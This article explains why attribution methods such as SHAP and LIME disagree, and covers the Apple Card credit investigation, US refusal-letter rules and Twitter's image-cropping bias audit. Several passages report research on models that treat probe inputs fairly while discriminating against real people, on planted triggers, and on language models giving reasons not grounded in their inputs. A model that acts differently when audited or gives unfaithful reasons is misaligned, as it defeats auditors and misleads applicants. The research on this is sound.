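The methods differ only when the software has B but not A. If it draws A from everybody, the output stays at the average of 0.5. B then adds nothing and A adds 0.5, whichever comes first, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. If the software instead infers that A must be 1 because B is, the output with B alone is 1. Whichever input comes first then adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

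Both answers are mathematically correct. The first identifies which inputs the model uses, and the second measures how much each input reveals about the model's output. A chart titled "feature importance" could show either.

Janzing and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, prefer the first answer because the second gives credit to an input that the model never uses. They argue that treating inputs as independent, which Lundberg and Lee did only as a shortcut, is the right method, and that efforts to replace it with better inference would make SHAP worse.

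Other researchers object that filling in inputs independently means running the model on people who could not exist. In the example, the software tries A = 1 with B = 0, which never occurs. At a bank it might try a 20-year-old with 30 years of repayments, and nobody has reason to care what a model predicts for such a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland agree with this objection for work on financial risk, because impossible cases can inflate the shares of closely related inputs.

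Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), a team that includes both of SHAP's creators, say in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of whether to treat inputs as independent should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a model on real loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's inputs by both methods. They then reset the top-ranked inputs to average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the ranking that treated inputs as independent. That method is more useful to a refused applicant, who wants to know what this particular model responded to.

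The inferred version could also help auditors. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from inputs such as age and waist size, but not body mass index. The inferred version still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with inputs the model did use. This is misleading as an account of the model, but it can expose indirect links. If a bank removes ethnicity from its model and postcode acts as a proxy for it, the independent version will give ethnicity a share of zero, while the inferred version may reveal the link.

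*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a further drawback of inference, which is that the credit for one model can spread over any number of related inputs. If the data scientist adds a third input, C, that also always equals A, each of the three gets about 0.17. A's share has fallen by a third although the model has not changed. An input with a small share may therefore be the only one the model uses.

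### How data scientists choose between explanations

SHAP is one of several attribution methods, and the others give further conflicting explanations. Besides LIME, they include gradient methods, which calculate how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such methods conflict and what people do about it in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

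Researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They were concerned when two explanations had different top inputs, ranked the top inputs differently or pointed in opposite directions. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

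Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measurements. The simplest is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

agreement = |top(E₁, k) ∩ top(E₂, k)| ÷ k

E₁ and E₂ are the two explanations, and the numerator counts the inputs that appear in both. If LIME and SHAP each list five inputs and three are the same, the agreement is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Stricter versions also require the inputs to have the same rank or direction.

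The researchers compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit records, possibly because these had 20 inputs and the COMPAS data had 7. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

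Next, the researchers showed conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities, and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and the least popular method only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a test of whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

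Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them by personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the easiest one to run. Five had no way of settling them. Only two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful to the model.

Drawing on experience in industry, Verma and Dickerson (2021) report in *Pitfalls of Explainable ML* that there was no agreed measure for comparing explanation methods and no established routine for using them to debug a model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Data scientists would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and still be wrong.

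Explanation methods still disagree with one another. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on one prediction that a patient had diabetes. A gradient method ranked family history first. SHAP ranked blood glucose first and counted body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and another gradient method counted it as evidence for diabetes. A doctor who saw only one of these charts would have no reason to suspect that other methods disagreed with it.

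### Explanations that hide a model's faults

If several explanations are defensible, a company can show the most convenient one. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained one person's result from a model that predicts income. SHAP ranked age as the most important input when it was given in years. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 bands without changing the model, age fell to fifth place. In some cases its rank moved by as many as 20 places. Grouping ages is routine in data science, so an analyst could make age discrimination harder to see by accident, and a company could do so deliberately.

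A model can also behave differently when an explanation tool is testing it. SHAP and LIME probe a model with artificial inputs, some of which look unlike any real customer. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate against real people while treating the artificial ones fairly, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. The impossible applicants in the Shapley dispute are therefore a practical concern for any auditor who relies on explanations from the company under investigation.

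Counterfactual explanations have a similar weakness, because several of them usually fit the same refusal. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), studies have found that people can often pick one that leaves out a sensitive input.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) divided 83 people into three groups and gave each group explanations of a biased model with a different amount of distracting detail. The detail led participants to give the model unjustified support.

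Rawal and colleagues check an explanation by taking the inputs it ranks highest, finding other cases with similar values for those inputs, and seeing whether the model gave them the same output. An explanation that hides the decisive input should fail, because the inputs it ranks highest will predict the output poorly. In their experiments the check caught every manipulated explanation. It would not settle the case of A and B, though, because B predicts the output perfectly, so an explanation that credited B alone would pass.

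### The errors that attributions still catch

A data scientist can accept these criticisms and still use attributions to look for gross errors, because a rough method may be good enough to show that a model depends on something absurd. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations this way, as one of several signals that a team uses to debug and validate a model.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) supports this with a test in which the right answer was known. When a single planted trigger controlled a model's decision, LIME ranked it first every time and SHAP did so in 97.6% of cases, compared with 8.5% for a random ranking. Triggers were harder to find when there were two and either was enough to control the decision. A cruder method that removes one input at a time found 64% of them, presumably because the remaining trigger still controlled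 the decision. A version of SHAP, which also tries combinations of inputs, found 98.8%. However, planted triggers are obvious faults, and a model that relies slightly too much on postcode would be much harder to catch.

Users can also overlook a fault that a tool reveals, as happened with the spike at age 38. People did somewhat better in an experiment reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a type of GAM to predict bicycle rentals but gave it too little data, so it learned oddities such as higher demand in strong winds. Forty-two people studied charts of the model and then made their own predictions, which were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model's. When asked where the model went wrong, they chose correctly about a third of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

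This result is better than those of Kaur and colleagues, but the task was easier. In this experiment, the researchers warned participants that the model was imperfect and let them practise with the true answers, and most people know that wind discourages cyclists. Every participant had the charts, so the experiment cannot separate the charts' effect from that of practice and common sense.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) did include a comparison without explanations. The team, mostly from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing inputs. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases such as financial transactions, some with an explanation and some with only the model's score. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate.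 Several made the participants more confident, and the version that infers missing inputs raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%.

These reviewers were judging cases, not looking for faults in the model, so the result does not rule out SHAP as a debugging tool. It is evidence against giving staff SHAP charts in the hope of better decisions. The researchers also found that common technical measures of an explanation's quality did not predict whether people would find it clear, so a data science team could choose the version with the best technical scores and still confuse readers.

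### Letting a language model explain the chart

Since so few people can read the charts, companies may want a language model to put them into words. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational interface where people could ask questions. People who used the conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the system too much, and overreliance was worse when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that people who receive an explanation think they understand more than they do.

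Kruschel and colleagues found no such benefit to understanding. Half of their participants could question a language model about the bicycle charts, and the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers. The two groups did equally well at predicting rentals, understanding the rental model and finding its errors. But neither group used its help much, and the study had only 42 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference.

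Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations more directly. They used a language model to turn SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use into short texts. Texts of this kind had scored well for clarity and plausibility in earlier work. Readers then did five tasks, such as estimating how far off a forecast was. They got 41.7% of these estimates right with the SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the text, which is no real difference. The texts did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. They did raise readers' confidence, which the researchers traced to the presence of a text rather than its content.

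The most worrying result involved forecasts based on abnormal inputs, which readers should have distrusted. Readers were worse at spotting these forecasts when given a written explanation, because the text made the strange inputs sound reasonable. The readers in this study were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people. Both models are now old, and human readers might be harder to reassure, although a chart alone was enough to reassure the data scientist who accepted the spike at 38.

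## Apple Card: explaining credit decisions to a regulator

In November 2019, Goldman Sachs faced public questions about an Apple Card credit decision that its customer service could not explain. The bank and Apple had launched the credit card that August. Apple's name was on the card, but according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), Goldman Sachs set the credit policy, decided on applications and managed customer service. People could apply on an iPhone and start using the card within minutes. Millions applied in the first few months.

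On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common, so he said the algorithm discriminated by sex. A customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or why the limits differed. A co-founder of Apple replied that he had also received a far better offer than his wife.

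Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before appealing. The department's report gives no reason for the two increases, so it's unclear whether the bank was correcting mistakes or trying to end a public argument.

### What the regulator tested

The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. It was looking for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately judging people by a characteristic such as sex, while disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that produces unequal results.

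The department's statisticians looked for disparate impact using regression, which estimates how a result varies with one characteristic while holding others constant. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department also found no policy of treating women differently, and concluded that the bank had not broken fair-lending law.

The published report does not list the regression's inputs or its numerical results, so outsiders cannot check them. The choice of inputs can change the result. For example, if women have shorter credit histories because couples tend to put the mortgage in the husband's name, a regression that holds credit history constant would treat the resulting gap in credit limits as legitimate. The department acknowledges that lawful factors can carry past discrimination into today's credit scores.

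This test did not require Goldman Sachs to explain its model, because a regulator can compare applications with outcomes even if the model is a black box. The department separately asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had sent the department a discrimination complaint. In each case the bank named the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, income, existing debt, missed payments and the share of available credit in use. The department judged that these factors were lawful and that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy.

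The report does not describe how the bank derived the factors. Its data scientists may have calculated Shapley values, or its staff may have read each credit file and picked out the weak points. The second method could produce a convincing list without anyone running the model. Since both methods could produce lawful factors that fit the bank's policy, the department's checks would not distinguish between them. Readers cannot judge from the report whether the explanations were faithful, but the regression result would hold even if some of the bank's lists were wrong.

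One of the factors, the credit score, also needs explaining. It combines many facts about a person's borrowing, and companies weigh those facts differently. Almost everyone who complained to the department believed their score should have earned them a card or better terms. Telling them that the score was the problem would have sent them to another company to ask why. The German credit bureau SCHUFA later tackled this difficulty by adopting a simpler score.

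### What the bank told customers

Goldman Sachs could explain every complainant's result to the regulator, but it had not adequately explained those results to the customers themselves. The department thought more openness could have reduced the confusion. Many couples assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. A short explanation of these differences might have answered many complaints, whether or not it persuaded people that the policy was fair.

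The bank had no general legal duty to provide an explanation. The department's report states that federal law requires lenders to explain refusals, but not the amount or terms of the credit they grant. But Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that a lender must also give reasons when it refuses to raise an existing limit or cuts one. Since 2011, lenders have also had to notify some customers who get materially worse terms than others because of their credit reports. Even so, a lender may not have to give reasons for a low limit on a new card.

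The department also criticised the rushed launch, saying the bank seemed unprepared for people to be surprised by its complex model. The CFPB (2024) records in a later consent order with Goldman Sachs that Apple could seek $25 million for each 90-day delay the bank caused. Presentations to the bank's board before the launch mentioned tight timelines and the bank's first large-scale outsourcing of customer contact work. These facts make it more likely that the bank was poorly prepared, but they don't prove why the agent could not answer the entrepreneur.

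Apple and Goldman Sachs later gave customers more information. In June 2020, they introduced Path to Apple Card, which offers some refused applicants approval if they complete steps such as paying loans on time, reducing debt and settling overdue balances. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card. The department expected many more approvals within weeks, but its figures include no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these people would have qualified anyway.

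Apple's website also began to describe the data behind credit decisions, including credit reports and disposable income, and to advise people on improving their chances. This is a partial global explanation. The department does not describe any new notice telling individual cardholders why they received their limits.

### What US law requires in a refusal letter

When Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, lenders openly judged applicants by sex, and a woman typically needed a male co-signer to borrow. Amendments in 1976 required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the law's purpose requires those reasons to be faithful. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and cite a harmless reason instead.

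Under the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender using a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The interpretation sets no number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. The letter may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Such a letter can be faithful to the decision and still leave the applicant unsure what the problem was. It explains much less than a court would order Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain under European law.

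A lender may have to give reasons even if it has not formally rejected an application. If a mortgage lender tells someone enquiring about a loan that it would not lend to them because of a past bankruptcy, the CFPB counts that as a refusal. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a notice when a lender refuses credit wholly or partly because of a credit report, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. These notices can prompt people to check their credit reports for mistakes. The New York department cites a 2013 federal study in which 5% of consumers had errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

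### From a score to a stated reason

Suppose a US lender has refused the applicant from the earlier examples, whose predicted risk of default was 30%. To write the refusal letter, the lender must find out which inputs contributed most to that figure and describe them in words.

Explaining a credit decision requires comparing the applicant with other people. Blattner and colleagues report that the rules allow a comparison with the average of all applicants, or with people whose scores were at or just above the pass mark. They also allow other methods that give substantially similar results.

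Next, the lender divides the difference in risk among the inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with baseline Shapley values. The software starts with the details of an approved applicant and replaces them, one group at a time, with those of the refused applicant. Suppose the approved applicant earns more and missed one payment instead of three:

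| Details taken from the refused applicant | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Income only | 18% |
| Missed payments only | 24% |
| Both | 30% |

The difference to explain is 16 points. Income adds 4 points if the software changes it first and 6 if it changes it second, so its share is the average, 5. Missed payments add 10 points if changed first and 12 if changed second, so their share is 11 and they become the leading reason.

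The lender can repeat the calculation with several approved applicants and take a weighted average:

Cⱼ = Σ ωᵣ × φⱼ(x, r)

Here x is the refused applicant and r is one of the approved applicants. φⱼ(x, r) is the share of input group j in that comparison, and ωᵣ is the weight the lender gives that comparison. The weights add up to 1. With six groups of inputs, each comparison takes 64 runs of the model, one for every combination of the two applicants' details. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) notes that baseline Shapley values skip the averaging that SHAP needs, which makes them easier to compute.

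The reasons can change depending on which approved applicant is used for comparison. If that applicant had also missed three payments but earned much more, missed payments would get a share of zero and income would account for the whole difference. The shares would still add up, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* acknowledges that this does not establish that the comparison was appropriate. As with SHAP, mixing the two applicants' details can also describe an applicant who could not exist.

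The lender then keeps the inputs that raised the risk and combines related ones. For example, a model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, which the lender can list as one problem in the letter. But grouping can hide what the applicant needs to know. If the lender combines the inputs about credit cards, their combined effect on the risk doesn't show whether the applicant owes too much or has too low a limit.

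The lender then translates each group into a reason code, a standard phrase such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Regulation B includes sample phrases. Blattner and colleagues say lenders use them partly to reduce legal uncertainty and partly to avoid revealing how they assess applicants.

Finally, the lender adds any reasons from outside the model. For example, if the lender automatically rejects everyone with a bankruptcy on record, analyzing the model would not reveal that rule. The applicant in this example might receive a letter that lists missed payments first and income second, but leaves out the 11 and 5 points and the bank's 20% limit.

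### Testing the tools that lenders can buy

Blattner and colleagues tested how well commercial and free tools find the inputs behind a refusal, which is the first part of this work. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, collaborated on the study with researchers at Stanford. The study's funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth.

The researchers used credit bureau records to build models that predicted whether credit card applicants would default within two years. Two of the models were relatively simple, with 44 inputs each. One was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and the other was a small neural network. The two complex models, a large collection of decision trees and a bigger neural network, used 652 inputs.

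The team selected 3,000 people whose predicted risk exceeded 10% and treated them as refused applicants. Five companies and four open-source methods then identified the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In one, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If the model approved many of these lookalikes, other inputs must have mattered. In the other, they altered the four inputs, in a favourable direction where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests with randomly chosen inputs:

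| Inputs named by | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, complex models | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, counting only inputs that raised risk | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 0 points | +1 point |

On the complex models, LIME was not much better than chance, while the SHAP tools in the first row did well in both tests. On the logistic regression, the results were closer, and LIME's inputs changed the risk more than SHAP's did. This may be because LIME fits a simple linear formula, which suits a simple model.

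Two other tools used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their contributions, ignoring the direction. The complex models approved up to 24% of these tools' lookalikes. A tool of this kind can list something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. For example, a long record of on-time payments could top the list if it lowered the applicant's predicted risk by more than any other input changed it. Anyone checking a lender's explanations would therefore need to know both that the lender uses SHAP and how it ranks the SHAP values.

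An input that the model ignores can pass the lookalike test if it is closely related to one that the model uses. Altering the inputs helps to catch this, since changing an ignored input has no effect. On the complex models, changing the inputs named by the SHAP tools in the first row always reduced the risk by more than changing closely correlated inputs did. Changing the inputs named by LIME did so only 56% of the time.

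The tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal. On the complex models, two SHAP tools of the better kind shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, while two LIME tools shared 0.3. When the researchers grouped the inputs by type of loan, agreement rose to 3.1 out of four for SHAP and 2.4 for LIME. They see this as a sign that much of the disagreement between the better tools was about closely related details. But there were only four loan categories, so even poor tools would often agree. Broad reason codes could similarly make an unreliable tool look consistent.

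### Reasons for refusal and routes to approval

Companies also had to suggest changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. The researchers told them which inputs could change in that time and by how much people's records typically did change. These are the averages across the companies' answers:

| Model | Changes suggested per applicant | Applicants the model would then approve |
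|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| Collection of decision trees | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

One company found changes that would get 98% of applicants approved by the decision-tree model, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person. Another approach got everyone approved by the logistic regression with four changes each, but about half of those changes fell outside the range the researchers had seen in real records over a year. In a model with hundreds of inputs, each input usually has little effect, so a short list of changes seldom reverses a refusal.

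The task may exaggerate the difficulty. Many inputs move together in real life, and someone who pays off a card will improve several at once. Some of the refused applicants were also far above the 10% limit.

For roughly a third of applicants, the changes a company suggested involved none of the inputs it had cited as reasons for refusing them. So a lender that wants to help people qualify, as Goldman Sachs did with Path to Apple Card, can't simply turn its reasons for refusal into advice.

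The study does not test the last step of a lender's work, translating the results into reason codes. Nobody could do this because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs. A letter based on four inputs that pass both tests could therefore still be misleading.

The study also offers some evidence on whether lenders would lose accuracy by using simpler models. Given one person who defaulted and one who did not, the collection of decision trees ranked the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression. Rudin might reply that the simple models had far fewer inputs and that nobody had refined them as a lender would. The researchers say they did not assess the value of interpretable models.

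### Where federal guidance stands in late 2026

The CFPB had issued two circulars on complex credit models. The 2022 circular, as Mondaq summarises it, required lenders to give specific reasons even where a model's developers did not fully understand its outputs. Blattner and colleagues add that it reminded lenders to check the accuracy of explanation tools that only approximate a model. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders using AI not to rely on the sample phrases when these did not fit the real reasons. The law firm Covington (2023) objected that the second circular conflicted with existing law and that the bureau had not consulted the public.

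The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

Much of what the 2023 circular said is also in Regulation B. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, checked in August 2026, still says that a lender cannot just tick the closest phrase on the form. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Lenders must therefore still give applicants accurate reasons, but the bureau no longer explicitly reminds them to check the tools that produce those reasons.

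A larger change came in 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau removed the regulation's support for disparate-impact claims, effective 21 July. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, lists two other changes, which concern discouraging applicants and special lending programmes. Neither removes the duty to give reasons. Under the amended regulation, a regression that found unequal outcomes would be less useful in a federal investigation like New York's. Lenders' stated reasons may matter more as evidence of deliberate discrimination, which remains illegal.

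On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators also replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on how banks should test and control their models. The new guidance, SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means that independent experts with enough influence to force changes should examine a model critically.

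Explanations play a modest role in SR 26-2. To check whether a model's design is sound, a bank may examine the theory behind it. Where that is impractical, the bank can compare the model with others or use measures of interpretability. A bank that buys a model from another company should still learn how it works and check its performance, even if the seller withholds the code. The guidance is not binding, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

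The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) adopted the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which Blattner and colleagues had cited when they wrote that developers must, in practice, show an intuitive and defensible link between each relationship in a lending model and the risk of default. Lenders may still look for such links without that guidance.

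SR 26-2 covers conventional AI models, such as collections of decision trees, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these, and the agencies say they plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of them. Language models could pose a particular problem for refusal letters. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested them on real mortgage applications, changing only the neighbourhood. One model adapted for finance cited credit history as a reason for refusal in 52.6% of cases for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for white ones. The researchers had given it no credit information about any applicant.

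## Twitter: investigating its own image-cropping model

Twitter used a model to choose which part of a photo to show in people's timelines when the whole photo would not fit. In September 2020, users found by experiment that when a picture contained a white person and a Black person, the crop often showed only the white person. In response, Twitter's researchers measured the bias and published their code. They suggested causes but could not confirm them. When they announced their results in May 2021, Twitter had already begun showing most photos uncropped in its phone apps. The company also paid outsiders to look for other faults in the model.

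### How the model chose a crop

Twitter introduced the model in January 2018 to keep photos a consistent size and let people see more tweets at a glance. It predicted saliency, meaning how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. Twitter trained it on eye-tracking data, which record where volunteers look when they see an image. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, describe how the software then produced a crop:

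1. It laid a grid over the photo, and the model gave every grid point a saliency score.
2. It found the point with the highest score.
3. It trimmed either the width or the height to get the required shape, keeping that point inside the crop. It repeated this for each shape that different screens needed.

There was one exception. If the scores on the left and right halves were almost mirror images, the software cropped around the centre.

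Suppose a tall photo has a woman's face at the top and a man's face at the bottom, with highest scores of 0.81 and 0.80. The crop shows the woman and leaves out the man because the highest score in the photo is on her face. A data scientist can explain that choice exactly, but it is much harder to explain why her face scored 0.81, since a neural network produced the number.

### Users test the model in public

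On Friday 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's crop favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Over the weekend, other users posted test pictures of people of different races, sexes and ages. The best known was a tall image of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell with a white gap between them. Twitter cropped it to show McConnell.

Kyra Yee worked on Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team. She told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that she woke on the Monday to many messages from colleagues and wondered, "What the heck is saliency?" She became one of the researchers who investigated the model.

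Anyone with an account could test the model without Twitter's help by uploading a picture and seeing how it was cropped. But as one user pointed out at the time, a few striking pictures cannot show that a model is biased in general. Another user ran 92 trials with standardised photographs of faces on a plain white background, and the model favoured Black faces over white ones.

### Why two internal tests disagreed

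Twitter had tested the model for bias before using it. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how staff put two faces into one picture in random order and recorded which face got the higher score. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. Twitter said its analyses so far had not shown racial or gender bias. It admitted that it should have published the method when it launched the model.

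Yee and colleagues ran a larger version. They took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared each pair of groups 10,000 times, each time joining one random photo from each group side by side and noting where the highest score fell.

Their measure was demographic parity, which here means that each group should win half the time. They define a lack of parity for group a, compared with group b, as:

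P(R = 1 | A = a) ÷ P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

The top of the fraction is how often the highest score falls on the person from group a, the bottom is how often it falls on the person from group b, and ε is the amount of inequality that the tester will tolerate. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported the results as distances from 50%:

| Comparison | Favoured group | Distance from 50% | Share of wins |
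|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 points | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 points | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 points | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 points | 52% |

For white and Black people, the fraction is 46 ÷ 54, or about 0.85. The gap was widest between white women and Black men, where the crop favored white women 63.5% of the time.

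The earlier test was probably too small to find the racial bias. With 200 trials, chance can easily move the result 7 points either way. A model that favoured white people 54% of the time would typically pick them in 108 of 200 trials, a result that an unbiased model could easily produce. With 10,000 trials, the margin shrinks to 1 point. The bias towards women was larger, and 200 trials would have had a better than even chance of detecting it, so the small sample is a less complete explanation for missing that bias. The two tests may also have used different kinds of photo. Twitter's statement does not identify the faces in the first test or give its scores.

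The margin of 1 point accounts only for chance in how Yee and colleagues drew photos from their collection. The groups in it ranged from 213 to 1,348 images, and a different collection could have produced different figures.

### What the researchers could say about the cause

Yee and colleagues looked for the cause by varying the test. Scaling all the photos to the same height made no significant difference. In another test, the model scored each photo separately and the researchers compared the highest score from each. The results still favoured women over men, but among men the racial bias now favoured Black people, and among women the advantage for white people shrank. The racial result therefore depended on the combined picture and not just on each person's photo.

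The researchers mainly suggested contrast as an explanation. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. The user's 92 trials fit this explanation, since Black faces did better against white backgrounds. The model also sometimes gave its highest score to an eye, and dark eyes stand out more on light skin. Women's faces tend to have more contrast than men's, perhaps partly because of make-up.

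Yee and colleagues looked through the photos and judged the backgrounds and eye colours themselves, and they call their explanations "only suggestive and not conclusive". A direct test, which they did not run, would have changed only the contrast of a photo. They also did not study whether the eye-tracking data already favoured some groups, which would have meant tracing the behaviour back to its source in training, as OpenAI later did with ChatGPT's flattery. They wrote that even if contrast was the cause, it would not excuse the result.

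The researchers could explain more clearly how the software could make a small bias worse. It always cropped around the single highest score, a rule they call argmax. In the example of the woman and the man, a difference of 0.01 is enough to crop him out every time somebody posts the photo. If a popular account shares it, millions of people may see only her. The researchers left it to later work to measure how much this mattered.

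### Outside researchers check the work

*Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"* praises Twitter for publishing its code but lists several omissions. Twitter would not share its set of celebrity photos, though it explained how to assemble a similar one. Twitter's paper did not mention the earlier test. It said Twitter had trained the model on three public datasets, while an older company blog post also mentioned "third-party saliency data", which Twitter had not identified. The researchers also tested other photos of Obama and McConnell instead of the actual picture.

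Another objection in the critique is that saliency may not be a stable thing to predict. People's eyes move around a picture, so measured saliency depends on whether their gaze is recorded after half a second or five. During the 2020 vice-presidential debate, a fly landed on Mike Pence's head and became the centre of attention. The model gave the fly little or no saliency and scored his facial features highly, as expected from its training.

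The same critics describe experiments that appear in full in an audit by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. The audit used standardised photographs and copied the tall format of the Obama picture. For each pair of groups, the researchers made 500 pictures and ran them through cropping software from Twitter, Google and Apple:

| Comparison | Twitter | Google | Apple |
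|---|---|---|---|
| White women – Black women | 409–91 | 180–209 | 104–396 |
| White men – Black men | 294–206 | 128–265 | 137–363 |
| White women – white men | 351–149 | 119–287 | 183–317 |

Google's figures do not add up to 500 because some of its crops showed only the blank space between the faces.

Twitter's software favoured the same groups as in the company's own study, but by much more. It chose white women over Black women 82% of the time, compared with 57% in Twitter's test. Prabhu and colleagues warn against treating either figure as a fixed property of the model. They found that changing a picture's lighting, background or proportions could radically alter the results, so a company could choose conditions that gave the answer it wanted. Twitter's 4% is therefore the bias for one collection of celebrity photos, and a different collection might reverse it.

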